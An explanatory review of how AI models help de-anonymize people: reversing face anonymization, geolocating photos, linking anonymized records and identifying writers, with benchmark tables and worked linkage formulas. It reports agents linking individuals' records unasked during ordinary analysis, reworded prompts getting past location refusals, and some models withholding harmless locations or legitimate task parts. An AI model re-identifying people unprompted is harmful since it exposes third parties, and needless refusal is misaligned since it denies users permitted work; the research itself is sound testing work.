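A sharp but wrong reconstruction of a blurred face can do more harm than an unreadable image. People may treat it as evidence and accuse someone who resembles it, whereas a blurred picture is visibly uncertain. Face recognition can make this worse. If a system's threshold is set so that it wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of strangers, comparing an invented face with 100,000 real people should return about 100 innocent people.

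A test should therefore score whether the restored face identifies the right person. *DiffMI* (2025), which studies how to recover faces from the numerical codes that recognition systems store, makes the same argument. An attacker does not need the original photograph, and any image recognisable as the same person breaches privacy, even if pose and lighting differ.

The quality of a restored picture can mislead about whether it identifies the right person. PULSE's portrait was sharp but wrong, while in tests by Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, recognition software could match some restored faces to the right people even though they did not look much like the originals. Todt and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the software identifies more people after restoration than before. This also avoids crediting a restoration program for people the software could already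 recognise through the filter.

### Solid masks and replacement faces

The simplest defence is to replace the whole face with a black box. Every face then gives the same output, so inverting the redaction, comparing candidates and training a recognizer all fail. For text, Hill and colleagues recommend covering the sensitive words with a solid bar or, better still, replacing them with a placeholder and making a new image, which also hides their length.

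Researchers who publish photographs for training AI have often preferred blurring faces to covering them with black boxes, because blurring seems to preserve more useful data. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that the difference is small. A model trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, classified 75.9% of test images correctly when faces were visible, 75.1% when black boxes covered them and 75.0% when they were blurred. Boxes lowered scores slightly more than blurring when the task was to work out people's poses. On one measure, the score fell from 63.5 to 61.0 with boxes and to 61.7 with blurring.

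A black box is less useful when viewers need to see someone's expression or the direction of their gaze, so newer methods replace the face with a synthetic one. Many use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. *NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) first computes which noise would have produced the original photograph, then runs the generator again while steering it away from the person's identity. The new face keeps the original pose, gaze and expression. The method can also leave part of the face unchanged, so a doctor could show a treated burn without showing the rest of the patient's face.

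NullFace takes the list of numbers that a recognition system uses to represent the face, reverses their signs, and uses the result to steer the generator. This makes the new face look different, but the change is easy to undo. An attacker who could read the new numbers accurately from the published face could reverse their signs again and get numbers that match the original person. The generator may not preserve the numbers accurately enough for this attack to work, but testers should check. *Beyond Inference Intervention* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the new identity at random, while making sure it is unrelated to the old one, which should reveal less about the original.

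Developers often test such methods by checking whether ordinary recognition software still matches the new face to the old one. This assumes that the attacker will not try to undo the change. Todt and colleagues tested an attacker who does try, by running photographs of other people through the anonymization method and training a model to turn the results back into the originals. The attacker does not need to know how the method works. If a social media site anonymizes faces automatically, for example, anyone could collect training pairs by uploading photographs. Todt and colleagues tested 15 methods, including older filters, and found that 11 were at least partly reversible.

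Rosberg and colleagues ran a similar attack on recent replacement methods. They trained a separate model to reverse each one, then used five recognition systems to look for the restored faces among the originals. The table shows how often the systems found the right person at two settings. The looser setting wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, and the stricter setting 1 in 100,000.

| Replacement method | Found at 1 in 1,000 | Found at 1 in 100,000 |
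|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

HYDRO, the researchers' own method, generates a replacement face, adds a little random noise to destroy hidden traces of the original, and uses a diffusion model to clean up the picture. Most of the protection comes from the noise. Without the noise or the clean-up, the attack found 97% of people at the looser setting. Adding only the noise cut this to 4%, though the pictures were much worse. HYDRO's generator also pushes the new identity towards the opposite of the old one, so the 97% result adds to the concern about NullFace.

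The researchers argue that nobody could exactly recover the face as it was before HYDRO added noise without knowing that noise. But an attacker only needs the identity, so the measured 8% is better evidence than this argument. The 8% comes from a slightly noisier setting than the one that gave HYDRO its best picture quality, where the figure was 10%. A different attack might do better. Even at 2%, an attacker could identify about 200 people in a collection of 10,000.

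Some replacement methods are meant to let an authorised person, such as an investigator with a secret key, reverse the anonymization. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) describes one such method. Depending on the recognition system, 0.3% to 0.6% of faces still matched the right person after anonymization, and 39% to 71% matched after restoration with the correct key. A wrong key produces a realistic face of someone else, so a user could mistake a failed restoration for a successful one.

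Testing wrong keys is not enough to show that such a method is secure. Labarbarie and colleagues found that a wrong key also failed to recover identities from RiDDLE, one of the methods in the table above. The trained attack used no key but found 47% of people at the looser setting.

Even a perfect replacement face leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. A footballer with a black box over the face may still be identifiable from the team shirt and number. *Latent Diffusion Models for Attribute-Preserving Image Anonymization* (Piano, Basci and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a method that regenerates the whole scene, with small changes to clothing, tattoos and the background. This hides more, but the result is no longer a record of the real scene, which makes it unsuitable for a newspaper or a court.

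## Metadata and location clues

A photograph or document usually carries information that does not appear on the screen. A phone can save the coordinates and time of a picture, along with the camera's make and model. An office document may contain its author's name and an edit history that includes deleted sentences. An image file may contain a small preview, called a thumbnail, that can still show the whole scene if an editing program crops the picture without updating the thumbnail. The time zone in the timestamps on a programmer's saved changes suggests where that person works.

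The hidden information stored in a photo file is called metadata, and it is easy to delete. But the picture itself may still show where someone took it, and AI models help much more with working out a location from the picture than with reading metadata.

### Hidden data in files

On December 3, 2012, Vice magazine published a photograph of John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee. He was in hiding because police in Belize wanted to question him about the killing of a neighbour. The photo came from an iPhone, and its embedded coordinates pointed to a hotel swimming pool in Izabal, Guatemala, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The security instructor John Bambenek wrote that any standard metadata tool would display them. Vice soon replaced the photo with a copy without coordinates, but too late, and Guatemalan police arrested McAfee two days later.

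New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that McAfee at first claimed he had falsified the coordinates. The arrest suggests he had not, but anyone can edit metadata, so a tester should not treat it as proof of location.

Cropping a picture can also leave data behind. In 2023 Simon Aarons and David Buchanan disclosed aCropalypse, a flaw in Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. Markup wrote the cropped screenshot over the start of the original file but did not shorten the file. If the original took up 900 kilobytes and the cropped version 300, the last 600 kilobytes of the saved file still came from the original. Image viewers stop reading where the new picture ends, so users saw nothing wrong.

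Daring Fireball's *'aCropalypse'* (2023) quotes Buchanan's explanation that the cause was a single missing letter. Google's code opened the file in mode "w" instead of "wt", where the t stands for truncation. An attacker could recover only part of the original, because the new picture had overwritten the beginning.

Google fixed its Pixel screenshot editor in March 2023, but the fix did not repair screenshots people had already shared over about five years. Tom's Hardware's *Bug Makes Windows 11 Snipping Tool Images Recoverable After Editing* reports a similar flaw in Microsoft's screenshot tool. Pixel Envy's *Google Pixel Screenshots Are Vulnerable to Revealing Cropped and Edited Areas* explains that the leftover data disappeared if a website re-encoded the screenshot, saving only the visible picture as a new file.

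Stripping metadata is an effective defence because the coordinates are stored separately from the picture. Removing them leaves nothing in the file that reveals what they were, whereas a redacted name can leave a gap whose width hints at the name. A tool that clears only the standard fields could miss leftover image data like that exposed by the aCropalypse bug, so it is safer to re-encode the picture as well.

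AI adds little to reading metadata, since free software already does it instantly and exactly. An agent would mainly help someone who could not write a short script to search thousands of files, as is also the case with text left under black redaction boxes.

### How models recognise a place

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can often infer from a photograph's contents where it was taken. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that most people don't know this.

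In the game GeoGuessr, players guess the location of a scene from Google Street View. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote down how they located 500 scenes. They most often cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. For example, short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap are found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. A shop sign in German would then narrow the location to Austria, and the shape of the mountains behind the shop might narrow it to one valley.

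Models combine visual clues with what they learned in training about which features occur where. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted the clues that three models mentioned into 102 categories. The ten most common included architectural styles, vegetation, lighting, street signs, licence plates and waste bins.

These explanations do not reliably show a photographer what to hide. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to name a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that are not in the picture. They scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by how well it agreed with an expert's. The experts averaged 57 against one another, and the best model scored 44. A text-only model given the answer but not the picture scored 18, and some small open models did only slightly better. Hiding the obvious clues may not help much either, since other clues remained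 when Luo and colleagues blurred them.

### How accurate the guesses are

How accurately AI models locate photographs depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) removed the metadata from four sets of photographs and asked 25 models for the coordinates. GPT-4.1, which did best, placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km, but only 19% to 23% of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Of 500 street scenes from around the world, it placed 11.6% within 100 km. About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained text, which probably explains much of the difference.

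Luo and colleagues used pictures more like those a stalker might use. They took 500 iPhone photographs in California, including selfies, homes and reflections in car bodies and glass. They compared 13 models with 268 people who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photographs. California law treats a location as "precise" if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 metres), so the researchers counted how often guesses came that close.

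| Guesser | Photos answered | Median error when answering | Share of all photos within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o answered only about one photograph in eight. Its median error was by far the lowest, but over the whole set it was no more useful than the inexperienced people. The other two models got within the legal radius about three times as often as people did. The researchers deliberately included house numbers and licence plates in some scenes, so these rates may be too high for ordinary snapshots.

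The best human players still do better than AI models. In Talreja and colleagues' test, the three experts named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for 91%. The comparison is rough because the experts' percentages appear to cover only the 150 scenes they all shared, while the models were tested on all 500.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, used 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals of 2023 and 2024. They let 23 models turn, zoom and move along the street, but not search the web. The score for each guess falls with distance:

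score = 5,000 × e^(−distance / 1,492 km)

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 km away. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. Each distance is the one that would earn the average score, which can differ from the average or median error. For example, a player who made one perfect guess and one 3,000 km off would score 5,000 and 669 points. The average score, 2,835, is equivalent to 847 km, but the average error is 1,500 km.

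The humans and the models also worked under different conditions. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates without a map. Using the better of two human guesses overstates the humans' accuracy.

Extra tools did not always help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when it could not move, with 4,646 points, equivalent to a guess about 110 km from the correct location. Moving mostly used up steps, and a model that ran out of steps before answering scored zero. Web search improved the scores of 7 of the 13 models tested on the championship rounds, but only 4 of them on a second set of 80 places. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on every championship round when it could search.

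Search can help a model more if the model is trained to use it. *REVERSE* (2026) describes a small model that learned which part of a picture to examine, what to search for and which results to trust. It placed 48.3% of the photos in one of the Flickr sets within 25 km of their true location, matching models more than ten times its size. An attacker could run a model that small on a home computer.

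A stalker who can identify locations as well as a champion would gain little from any of these models except speed. Most people lack that skill, and the models already far outperform them.

### From a place to a person

McAfee's pursuers already knew his identity and wanted his location. In such cases, revealing a location can be enough to cause harm. Luo and colleagues cite the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka, whose stalker used a reflection in her eyes to work out where she lived. They included reflections in their test for this reason, but the models did worst on them, getting within 564 metres only 3.5% of the time on average.

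For an attacker, naming the owner of an anonymous account is harder than estimating where they are, because many people may live within the margin of error. A circle with a radius of 564 metres, small enough to count as a legally "precise" location, covers one square kilometre. In a suburb with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, it would contain 3,000 candidates. A circle with a radius of 4.4 km, GPT-5's median error, would contain about 180,000.

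Other details can then narrow the search further. Suppose one resident in 50 matches the age and sex of the person in the picture, and one in 100 owns the same unusual breed of dog. If these traits are unrelated, an average of 0.6 of the 3,000 residents would match both by chance. The attacker would find at least one wrong match about 45% of the time, so the result is a strong lead but not an identification. A second photograph from the person's gym or workplace could identify them, just as a series of places can identify the owner of a mobile phone.

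A home's location can help identify someone because only a few people live there and the address can often be looked up. Homes are harder to locate, though. In Luo and colleagues' test, the share of guesses within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for homes than for pictures of a person in a public place, and it fell by nearly 3 more points when the picture showed a person at home. Mao and colleagues asked models to name the place they were in. The five best models got the country right at least 81% of the time, but got the street right in only three to five of 11 cases.

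Working out which restaurant or stadium appears in an image does not identify anyone by itself, since thousands of people may have been there. It can still expose people whose faces are visible, for instance by showing which protest they attended, and blurring the faces would not hide the location.

A test should report both how close the model came to the photograph's actual location and how many people remained possible matches after it had used everything else in the picture.

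### Refusals and limits on detail

Some models often decline to locate sensitive photographs. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, collected 1,200 pictures and had people judge whether a model should reveal the exact place each was taken, only the city or country, or nothing. Under their guidelines, a model should reveal nothing about pictures of children, illegal acts or politically sensitive events. The researchers then asked models where each picture was taken, either directly or through a series of narrower questions.

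| Model | Located photos it should have withheld, asked directly | The same, asked in stages | Gave too little detail, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 99% | 7% |
| o3 | 72% | 99% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 38% | 39% |

No model both protected people well and shared harmless locations. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people best, but it also withheld locations that the annotators considered harmless, such as those of well-known landmarks.

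A model that refuses to guess a location may still be able to identify it. On Mao and colleagues' second set of places, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points because it often declined to guess. On the places where it did answer, it averaged 4,324, close to the best models, though it may have answered the easier ones. When Luo and colleagues reworded their request, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered. It guessed within 564 metres for only 4% of those photographs, so in this case the model had refused few that it could locate precisely.

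Developers may be able to make such limits more selective. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found that a model's internal activity before it answers predicts the appropriate level of detail better than its answer does. They used this signal to adjust the answers of four open models. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, revealed too much about 44% of the pictures before the adjustment and 31% after it. Retraining the model instead cut this to 13%, but the retrained model more often withheld too much. Neither method would stop someone who downloads and runs the original model.

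## Linking records across datasets

An address helps identify someone because other records connect addresses with names. Attackers can identify people across whole databases in the same way, by matching records without names to records that have them, which researchers call linkage.

### Hospital records and a voter list

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees after removing names but not birth dates, sexes or ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, looked for the record of Governor William Weld, who had collapsed in public in May 1996 and gone to hospital. She bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. According to a well-known account quoted in Barth-Jones (2012), *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of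 them were men, and only Weld among those three lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent Weld's medical records to his office.

Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that these three details make 87% of Americans unique. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that it came partly from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. The lower figure is easier to trust because Golle published the full method.

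The census does not publish exact birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is:

(364/365)^(n − 1)

For 174 people this is 62%. For 1,000, as in a student district, it is 6%. Applying this to every ZIP code and county in the 2000 census gave these shares of unique people:

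| Known besides sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Deleting the day and month of birth therefore protects almost everyone against an attacker who has only these details.

Sweeney later tested the attack on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA and health details without their names. About 579 of them had given a full birth date, sex and ZIP code, and Sweeney's team named 241 of these (42%) using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches, according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013).

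### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its subscribers would like. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 anonymous subscribers. Each rating had a film, a score from one to five stars, and a date. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

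Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker who knew a handful of a person's film ratings could find that person's record in an anonymized dataset. Film ratings have no fixed set of quasi-identifiers, since an attacker might learn about any of the films a person has rated, for example in a conversation at work. But hardly any two records are alike, because there are thousands of films and most people rate a tiny fraction of them.

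The attack has three steps. The attacker first gives every record in the dataset a score for how well it fits the known ratings:

score = sum of (weight × similarity) over the known films
weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

Rare films weigh more because fewer people could have rated them. The attacker then measures how far the best record stands clear of the second best, compared with how much the scores vary overall:

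eccentricity = (best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

If the gap between the two highest match scores, measured in standard deviations, is below a chosen threshold (1.5 for the Netflix data), the attacker concludes that the target is not in the dataset or that the evidence is too weak. Otherwise the attacker picks the highest-scoring record.

Suppose an attacker knows three films that a colleague rated: a hit that 100,000 subscribers rated, a drama that 1,000 rated and a documentary that 10 rated. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 1/5, 1/3 and 1. (Another base would scale all the scores equally and leave the result the same.) Similarity is 1 if a record includes the film and its rating and date are within one star and 14 days of those the attacker knows, and 0 otherwise. The dataset has six records.

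| Record | Hit (0.20) | Drama (0.33) | Documentary (1.00) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | match | | | 0.20 |
| B | match | match | | 0.53 |
| C | | match | match | 1.33 |
| D | | | | 0 |
| E | match | | | 0.20 |
| F | | | | 0 |

Record C is the colleague's, but the attacker misremembers when the colleague saw the hit, so that film does not match. B and C each match two films and would tie without the weights, which put C ahead by 0.80. Dividing that lead by the standard deviation, 0.46, gives an eccentricity of 1.7, so the attacker accepts C.

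If the attacker had not known about the documentary, B would have scored highest, at 0.53, followed by C at 0.33. That lead is only 1.1 standard deviations, so the attacker would have named nobody. Without the second test, the attacker would have picked B, the wrong person.

For the real data, Narayanan and Shmatikov used a similarity score that falls gradually as ratings and dates move apart. They simulated an attacker's knowledge by taking ratings from a subscriber's record and adding errors. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, they could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates up to three days off, they could single out 68%. Without dates, they could find 84% of subscribers from eight ratings, six of them correct, if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

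Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the best match could have been a stranger with a similar record. To test for this, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again. It usually gave the correct result, which was no match.

These tests show that a few facts can single out a row, but not that an attacker can obtain those facts and attach a name to the row. To test this, the researchers searched the Netflix data for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film website. Two stood out, with eccentricities of 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or less. One of the two Netflix records suggested political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not reveal. The researchers could not confirm either match. Their method has since become a baseline for attacks that use language models.

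### Search logs and phone locations

Also in 2006, AOL published the web searches of more than 650,000 users, replacing their usernames with pseudonyms but leaving the searches unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reports that New York Times reporters soon identified one woman, whose searches included her town and her own name. AOL's chief technology officer left over the affair.

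People's movements are even more distinctive than the films they watch. de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. The share varies with the place and the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% for phone users in Shenzhen, and a model in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives estimates of at least 43% for 20 million people. These figures count people whose traces were unique, not people who were named. To put a name to a trace, an attacker would still have to know where a particular person was at four different times.

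### Does a unique match identify anyone?

Barth-Jones argued that even the Weld case proved less than people thought. Cambridge's voter list covered only about 55% of the city's population, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code as Weld. Barth-Jones estimated a 62% to 66% chance that Weld was the only match, based on census counts of 150 to 174 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code. News reports of Weld's televised collapse made the identification secure by giving the hospital, the date and the diagnosis, but few patients receive such coverage.

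This calculation exaggerates the doubt because it counts all 174 men, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If 35% were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's estimate for adults in the city, only about 61 men could have matched Weld without appearing on the list. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85%. The objection still holds in principle, since an attacker with an incomplete list can't be sure that a match is right.

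Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, replied that an attacker can work out how sure to be. Their model learns from a sample how common each detail is and which details tend to go together. From this it estimates p, the probability that a random person has the same combination of details as the target. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has it is:

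(1 − p)^(n − 1)

For Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, the model gives a 58% chance that he was unique, a little below Barth-Jones's figure. But a match can be correct even if the target is not unique. If one other person fits, the attacker has a one in two chance of being right, and if two others fit, one in three. Under the model, there is about a 32% chance that one other man fits and about a 9% chance that two do. The chance that Sweeney had the right record was therefore roughly 0.58 + 0.32/2 + 0.09/3, or 77%.

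Further details quickly raise the chance that a person is unique. Weld had five children, and if the hospital data had included that number, his chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic details, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. Rocher and colleagues also checked the model against US census data, training it on 1% of the records. About 5% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not.

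The other main objection is that the famous attacks were on badly protected data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls the Weld, AOL, Netflix and genome data "barely or very poorly de-identified". El Emam and colleagues looked for every attack published up to October 2010 that had actually re-identified people, and found 14. The attacks re-identified 26% of records on average, but only two of the 14 were on data that met a recognised standard, and only one of those two involved health records.

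A team working for the US health department tried to identify patients in about 15,000 hospital records. The records contained no full birth dates or full ZIP codes, as US health privacy rules require. The team matched them against a commercial database, and the hospitals checked the results. Two matches were correct, or 0.013% of the records. Barth-Jones cites testimony from 2007 in which Sweeney similarly estimated that birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP code would single out only 0.04% of Americans.

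Rocher and colleagues show that publishing only a sample of detailed records is a poor defence, because an attacker can estimate how likely a match is to be right. This does not refute the result of the health department's experiment, since they did not test records as coarse as the ones used there, and they named nobody. The critics have shown that coarse records can resist linkage on a few demographic details. Beyond that, their evidence is limited, because it rests largely on one experiment with the tools of about 2010. El Emam and colleagues also acknowledge that successful attackers may keep quiet. All of them consulted on de-identification, and El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics, but their review did not mention this until a 2015 correction. A recent review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, still relies on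 their finding, but notes that none of the six attacks on health data involved clinical text.

Both sides assumed that linkage is hard work. Barth-Jones thought that a lone attacker was unlikely to track down every man aged about 50 among 35,000 residents to check their birthdays, and that linking well-protected data took serious mathematical and computing skills.

### Agents in place of algorithms

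*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work without a specialist. The researchers first repeated the Netflix attack on a smaller scale, with 1,000 subscribers drawn at random. They gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with dates shifted by up to 21 days and half of the ratings changed by a star, and asked it to find that subscriber among the 1,000. The agent could write and run code but not search the web, and its plain-language instructions only told it to compare films, ratings and dates. The researchers also ran Narayanan and Shmatikov's method on the same data, with two settings for how far apart dates could be.

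| Ratings known | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

All the methods did well with four or more ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 did far better than the others, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the classical method and its results varied widely between samples. Claude often kept several candidates, whereas GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them.

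The study's summary compares GPT-5's 79.2% with the classical method's 56.0%, but 60.2% is the fairer baseline. The 14-day setting behind the 56.0% excludes about a third of the correct dates, because the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. Some of the remaining gap may come from GPT-5 guessing more readily. The classical method names nobody when the best two records are close, which doesn't lower its precision but counts as a failure here. Ko and colleagues do not report how often each method named the wrong person. Every target was in the candidate pool, which was 480 times smaller than the real one.

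The agents' main advantage in this test was that they needed no expert. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent an algorithm and tune it to film ratings, while an agent performed almost as well or better after reading a short description of the task.

The AOL logs were a harder test because they came with no list of candidates. The researchers removed search histories in which users seemed to have searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. They gave these to a Gemini agent with web access and could corroborate 10 of its identifications from public sources. In one case, the searches pointed to a specialised profession, some local institutions and certain kinds of venue, and only one person in the public records fit all three.

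The New York Times identified an AOL user with the help of her searches for her own name. The agent named 10 of 40 users without that clue, using searches that were 20 years old. The researchers had picked promising search histories, so this success rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general. No one confirmed the names with the people concerned, and no human investigator tried the same 40 histories.

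The same kind of agent was also tested on conversations with AI systems. It named six scientists from redacted interviews about how they use AI, mostly by matching their descriptions of their methods to published papers. In one case, a researcher's public profile used nearly the same phrasing as the interview. The last test used 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. By combining clues across the conversations, the agent named one person, who was in the group. Most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad set of people.

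None of these tests used coarse tables like the ones the critics defend. If thousands of people share every detail in a record, better matching cannot tell them apart. An agent could still help by finding more facts that distinguish them, such as Weld's five children, but only if the released record also contains those facts.

### Linkage that nobody asked for

Someone may also identify people in anonymized data without intending to. To test this, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one with customer or staff identifiers and one without. The tables share five columns, two of which are distinctive enough to link a record, and exactly one person appears in both tables.

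In one case, a company has one table of customers and their purchases and another of anonymous product reviewers. The user makes one of three requests. The first is for an ordinary analysis of whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second is to check whether any customer appears in both tables. The third is to find a named customer's anonymous reviews. The tables stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the request.

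The researchers ran 60 cases with each request and counted how often the agent linked the right two records at any point. They then repeated the test with an added instruction not to re-identify anyone.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| The same, with the instruction | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
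| The same, with the instruction | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Find a named customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| The same, with the instruction | 20% | 2% | 3% |

Claude 4.5 linked the right person in about three-quarters of the cases in which the user had asked only for an analysis. The design encourages this, because the researchers kept only tasks that need both tables, and joining them row by row is a natural way to use both. It was not the only way, though, since GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks and linked someone in only 13%.

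The two models' rates were 64 points apart during ordinary analysis but 7 points apart when the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables. A test made up only of explicit requests would therefore have missed most of the difference.

InferLink's tables are far simpler than real ones. Each has ten people and no near-duplicates, so an agent that tries to link them will usually succeed. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents try than of how well they would do on a company's full database.

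The added instruction stopped most of the linkage, but it also reduced the share of ordinary analysis tasks completed by 5 to 10 percentage points. On requests about a named customer, the share completed fell only from 87% to 82% for GPT-5, but from 99% to 45% for Claude 4.5 because it also refused legitimate parts of the task.

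## Identifying a writer from the text alone

The attacks on hospital records, film ratings and search logs all identified people by matching facts about them. Style can also identify a writer, because people differ in their vocabulary, punctuation and habits of argument. Models can use both facts and style, and researchers test them on three tasks that are easy to confuse.

| Task | What the attacker supplies | What the model returns |
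|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Texts by one person | A city, age or job |
| Authorship verification | Two texts | Whether one person wrote both |
| Naming the author | One text | A name or username |

### Inferring a writer's city, age or job

A remark about snow in May suggests where someone lives, as does the spelling "towards", which is more common outside America. A model can use such clues with only general knowledge of what different kinds of people write, so it can draw inferences about people who never appeared in its training data.

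*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models can infer a writer's personal details from ordinary forum posts. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the study used the comments of 520 Reddit users, whom human readers had labelled by age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6% of the time. The study also compared the models with humans on time and accuracy. From this comparison, the survey concludes that the risk is not unique to language models, which mainly speed up the attack.

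Inferring a writer's attributes does not by itself identify the writer. If GPT-4 were equally good at all eight attributes and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for 0.846⁸, or 26%, of people. An attacker who searched for someone who matched all eight would therefore usually exclude the right person. With four attributes, GPT-4 would get them all right for about half of people.

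GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models can apparently work from much less text. A commenter on *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an example from Claude Opus 4.6's documentation in which the model recognised a native Russian speaker from six rather bland English words.

### Comparing two texts

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is much older than language models. One standard method, Burrows' Delta, counts very common words, because a writer uses "the" and "but" at about the same rate whatever the topic. Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two employees wrote an anonymous letter. The table shows how often each word appears per 1,000 words.

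| Word | Average writer | Standard deviation | Letter | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 50 | 52 | 66 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| which | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The investigator first converts each rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. For the letter these are −1.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and for employee A they are −0.8, 1.0 and 0. Delta is the average gap between the two sets:

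(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.4

Employee B's distance from the letter is 1.87, so A's writing is much closer. A real analysis would use far more features. Desai and colleagues used Delta to compare the styles of AI models, counting 150 common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length. Even two halves of the same model's output were about 0.2 apart, so an investigator has to decide how small a distance counts as a match.

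The method works poorly on short texts. In a 200-word comment, one extra "but" raises the rate by 5 per 1,000 words, or 2.5 standard deviations in this example. The method also needs writing samples from the right person. If a third employee wrote the letter, A would still be the closest match.

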